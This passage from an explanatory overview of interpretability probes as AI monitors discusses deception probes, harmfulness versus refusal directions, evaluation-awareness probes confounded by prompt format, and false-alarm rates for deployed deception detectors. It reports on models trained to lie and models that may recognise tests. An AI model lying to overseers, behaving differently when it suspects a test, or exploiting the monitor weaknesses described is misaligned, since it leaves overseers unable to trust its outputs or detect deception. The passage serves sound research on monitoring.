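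The drop is consistent with the probes partly detecting instructions to lie. But training a model to lie may also change how it represents lies, and the probes would then fail even if they had originally detected lying itself. Training probes on some of these models and testing them on the others could help separate the two explanations.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Researchers have had more success separating harmfulness from refusal, two concepts whose labels they can check. Chat models refuse most harmful requests, so a probe trained to recognise harmful requests could easily be detecting the coming refusal instead. Telling the two apart requires harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

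*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that the two concepts are easiest to distinguish by position. A chat model's input ends with a few fixed formatting tokens after the user's instruction. At the last token of the instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. After the formatting tokens, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. Removing those tokens also made refusals less common:

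| Model | Harmful requests refused, with the tokens | Without the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 Instruct 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

These rates show that the final tokens matter for refusal, but not that the model still recognises the harm without them, so the evidence for two concepts has to come from the clusters and from steering. Steering towards harmfulness made models refuse, as steering towards refusal would. This could be because models refuse requests they judge harmful, or because the two directions represent the same concept. The researchers therefore designed a task with inverted replies, in which a judgement of harm and a tendency to refuse should lead to different answers. Steering along the two directions had opposite effects on this task, which would be very unlikely if both represented the same concept.

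A probe could easily confuse harmfulness with refusal. When a model refuses 96 to 100% of harmful requests, the two labels almost never disagree in a training set of ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. The probe may then track either one, depending on which token the researcher reads. The difference matters most when the model accepts a harmful request, because a probe for refusal would give that request a low score.

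### Evaluation awareness and test format

A probe for evaluation awareness could instead be tracking the format of the test, which is the most obvious alternative. Benchmarks tend to use multiple-choice questions and fixed layouts, whereas ordinary users write more freely. Noël found that the wording of the training prompts is another possible explanation. He notes that researchers build directions for refusal and truthfulness by the same method and are just as free to choose the prompts.

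Separating the context from its format takes four groups of prompts:

| | Benchmark format | Free format |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | usual test prompts | test prompts rewritten as ordinary requests |
| Ordinary use | user requests rewritten as test questions | usual user requests |

A probe that detects only format can perfectly separate the usual test prompts from the usual user requests, but it does no better than chance when the prompts share a format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) varied format and context separately on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using another language model to rewrite the prompts and matching their lengths. It concludes that probes for evaluation awareness can respond to a prompt's format instead of its context, and that monitoring based on them could create false confidence. The experiment covers linear probes on one fairly small model, and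 some of its datasets only approximate the context they stand for.

Prompt format is hard to separate from test awareness because it is also evidence of a test. If a user's request is a question with four lettered answers, a model could reasonably guess that it is being tested. A probe that responds to the format could therefore be detecting awareness of a test, even though the prompt is labelled "ordinary use". The contrast can show that a probe doesn't track the true context, but deciding whether the model believes it is in a test would take further evidence, such as what it writes in its reasoning or how its behaviour changes.

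### When a detector can be useful without being specific

Developers may reply that a monitor only has to catch bad outputs, whatever its score represents. For example, a deception probe that mainly detects false text can still find many lies. This is a good reply when an alarm only leads to a closer look and the developers have measured false alarms on the kind of traffic the monitor will see.

Suppose a model produces 100,000 replies, 100 of them deceptive, and a probe flags 90 of those. It also flags half of the honest replies that discuss deception and 0.5% of all other honest replies. The number of false alarms depends on how many honest replies discuss deception, which varies with where developers use the probe.

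| Service | Honest replies that discuss deception | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 1% | 994 | 8% |
| Advice on avoiding fraud | 60% | 30,170 | 0.3% |

For the general assistant, the probe is useful even though most of its alarms are false, because a slower and more careful check has to examine only about 1,100 replies instead of 100,000. For the fraud service, the same probe flags nearly a third of all replies, because it is sensitive to the subject, which is rare in the general assistant's replies but common in the fraud service's.

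Ying and colleagues recommend training probes on the most diverse data possible, but warn that even then a probe may miss a type of deception it has never seen. They suggest that general directions may be good enough for monitoring, though not for steering.

Probes also need to be compared with simpler methods. Anthropic found that asking a model whether its own statements were truthful detected lies with an average AUROC of 0.82, even when the model had been trained to lie. Its best method, which put the same question to a model trained for honesty, reached 0.88. The lying models had not learned to defend their lies when questioned, so asking directly might work less well on a model that had.

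A probe's usefulness does much less to excuse its lack of specificity when its score is supposed to reveal something about the model itself. An auditor who wants to know whether a model believes its own safety claims can't verify each alarm with a conclusive second check, because no one has independent access to the model's beliefs. Comparisons between models have the same problem, since two models that are equally aware of being tested can get different scores because they respond differently to the prompt's wording. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe, though they may still be useful alongside other tools.
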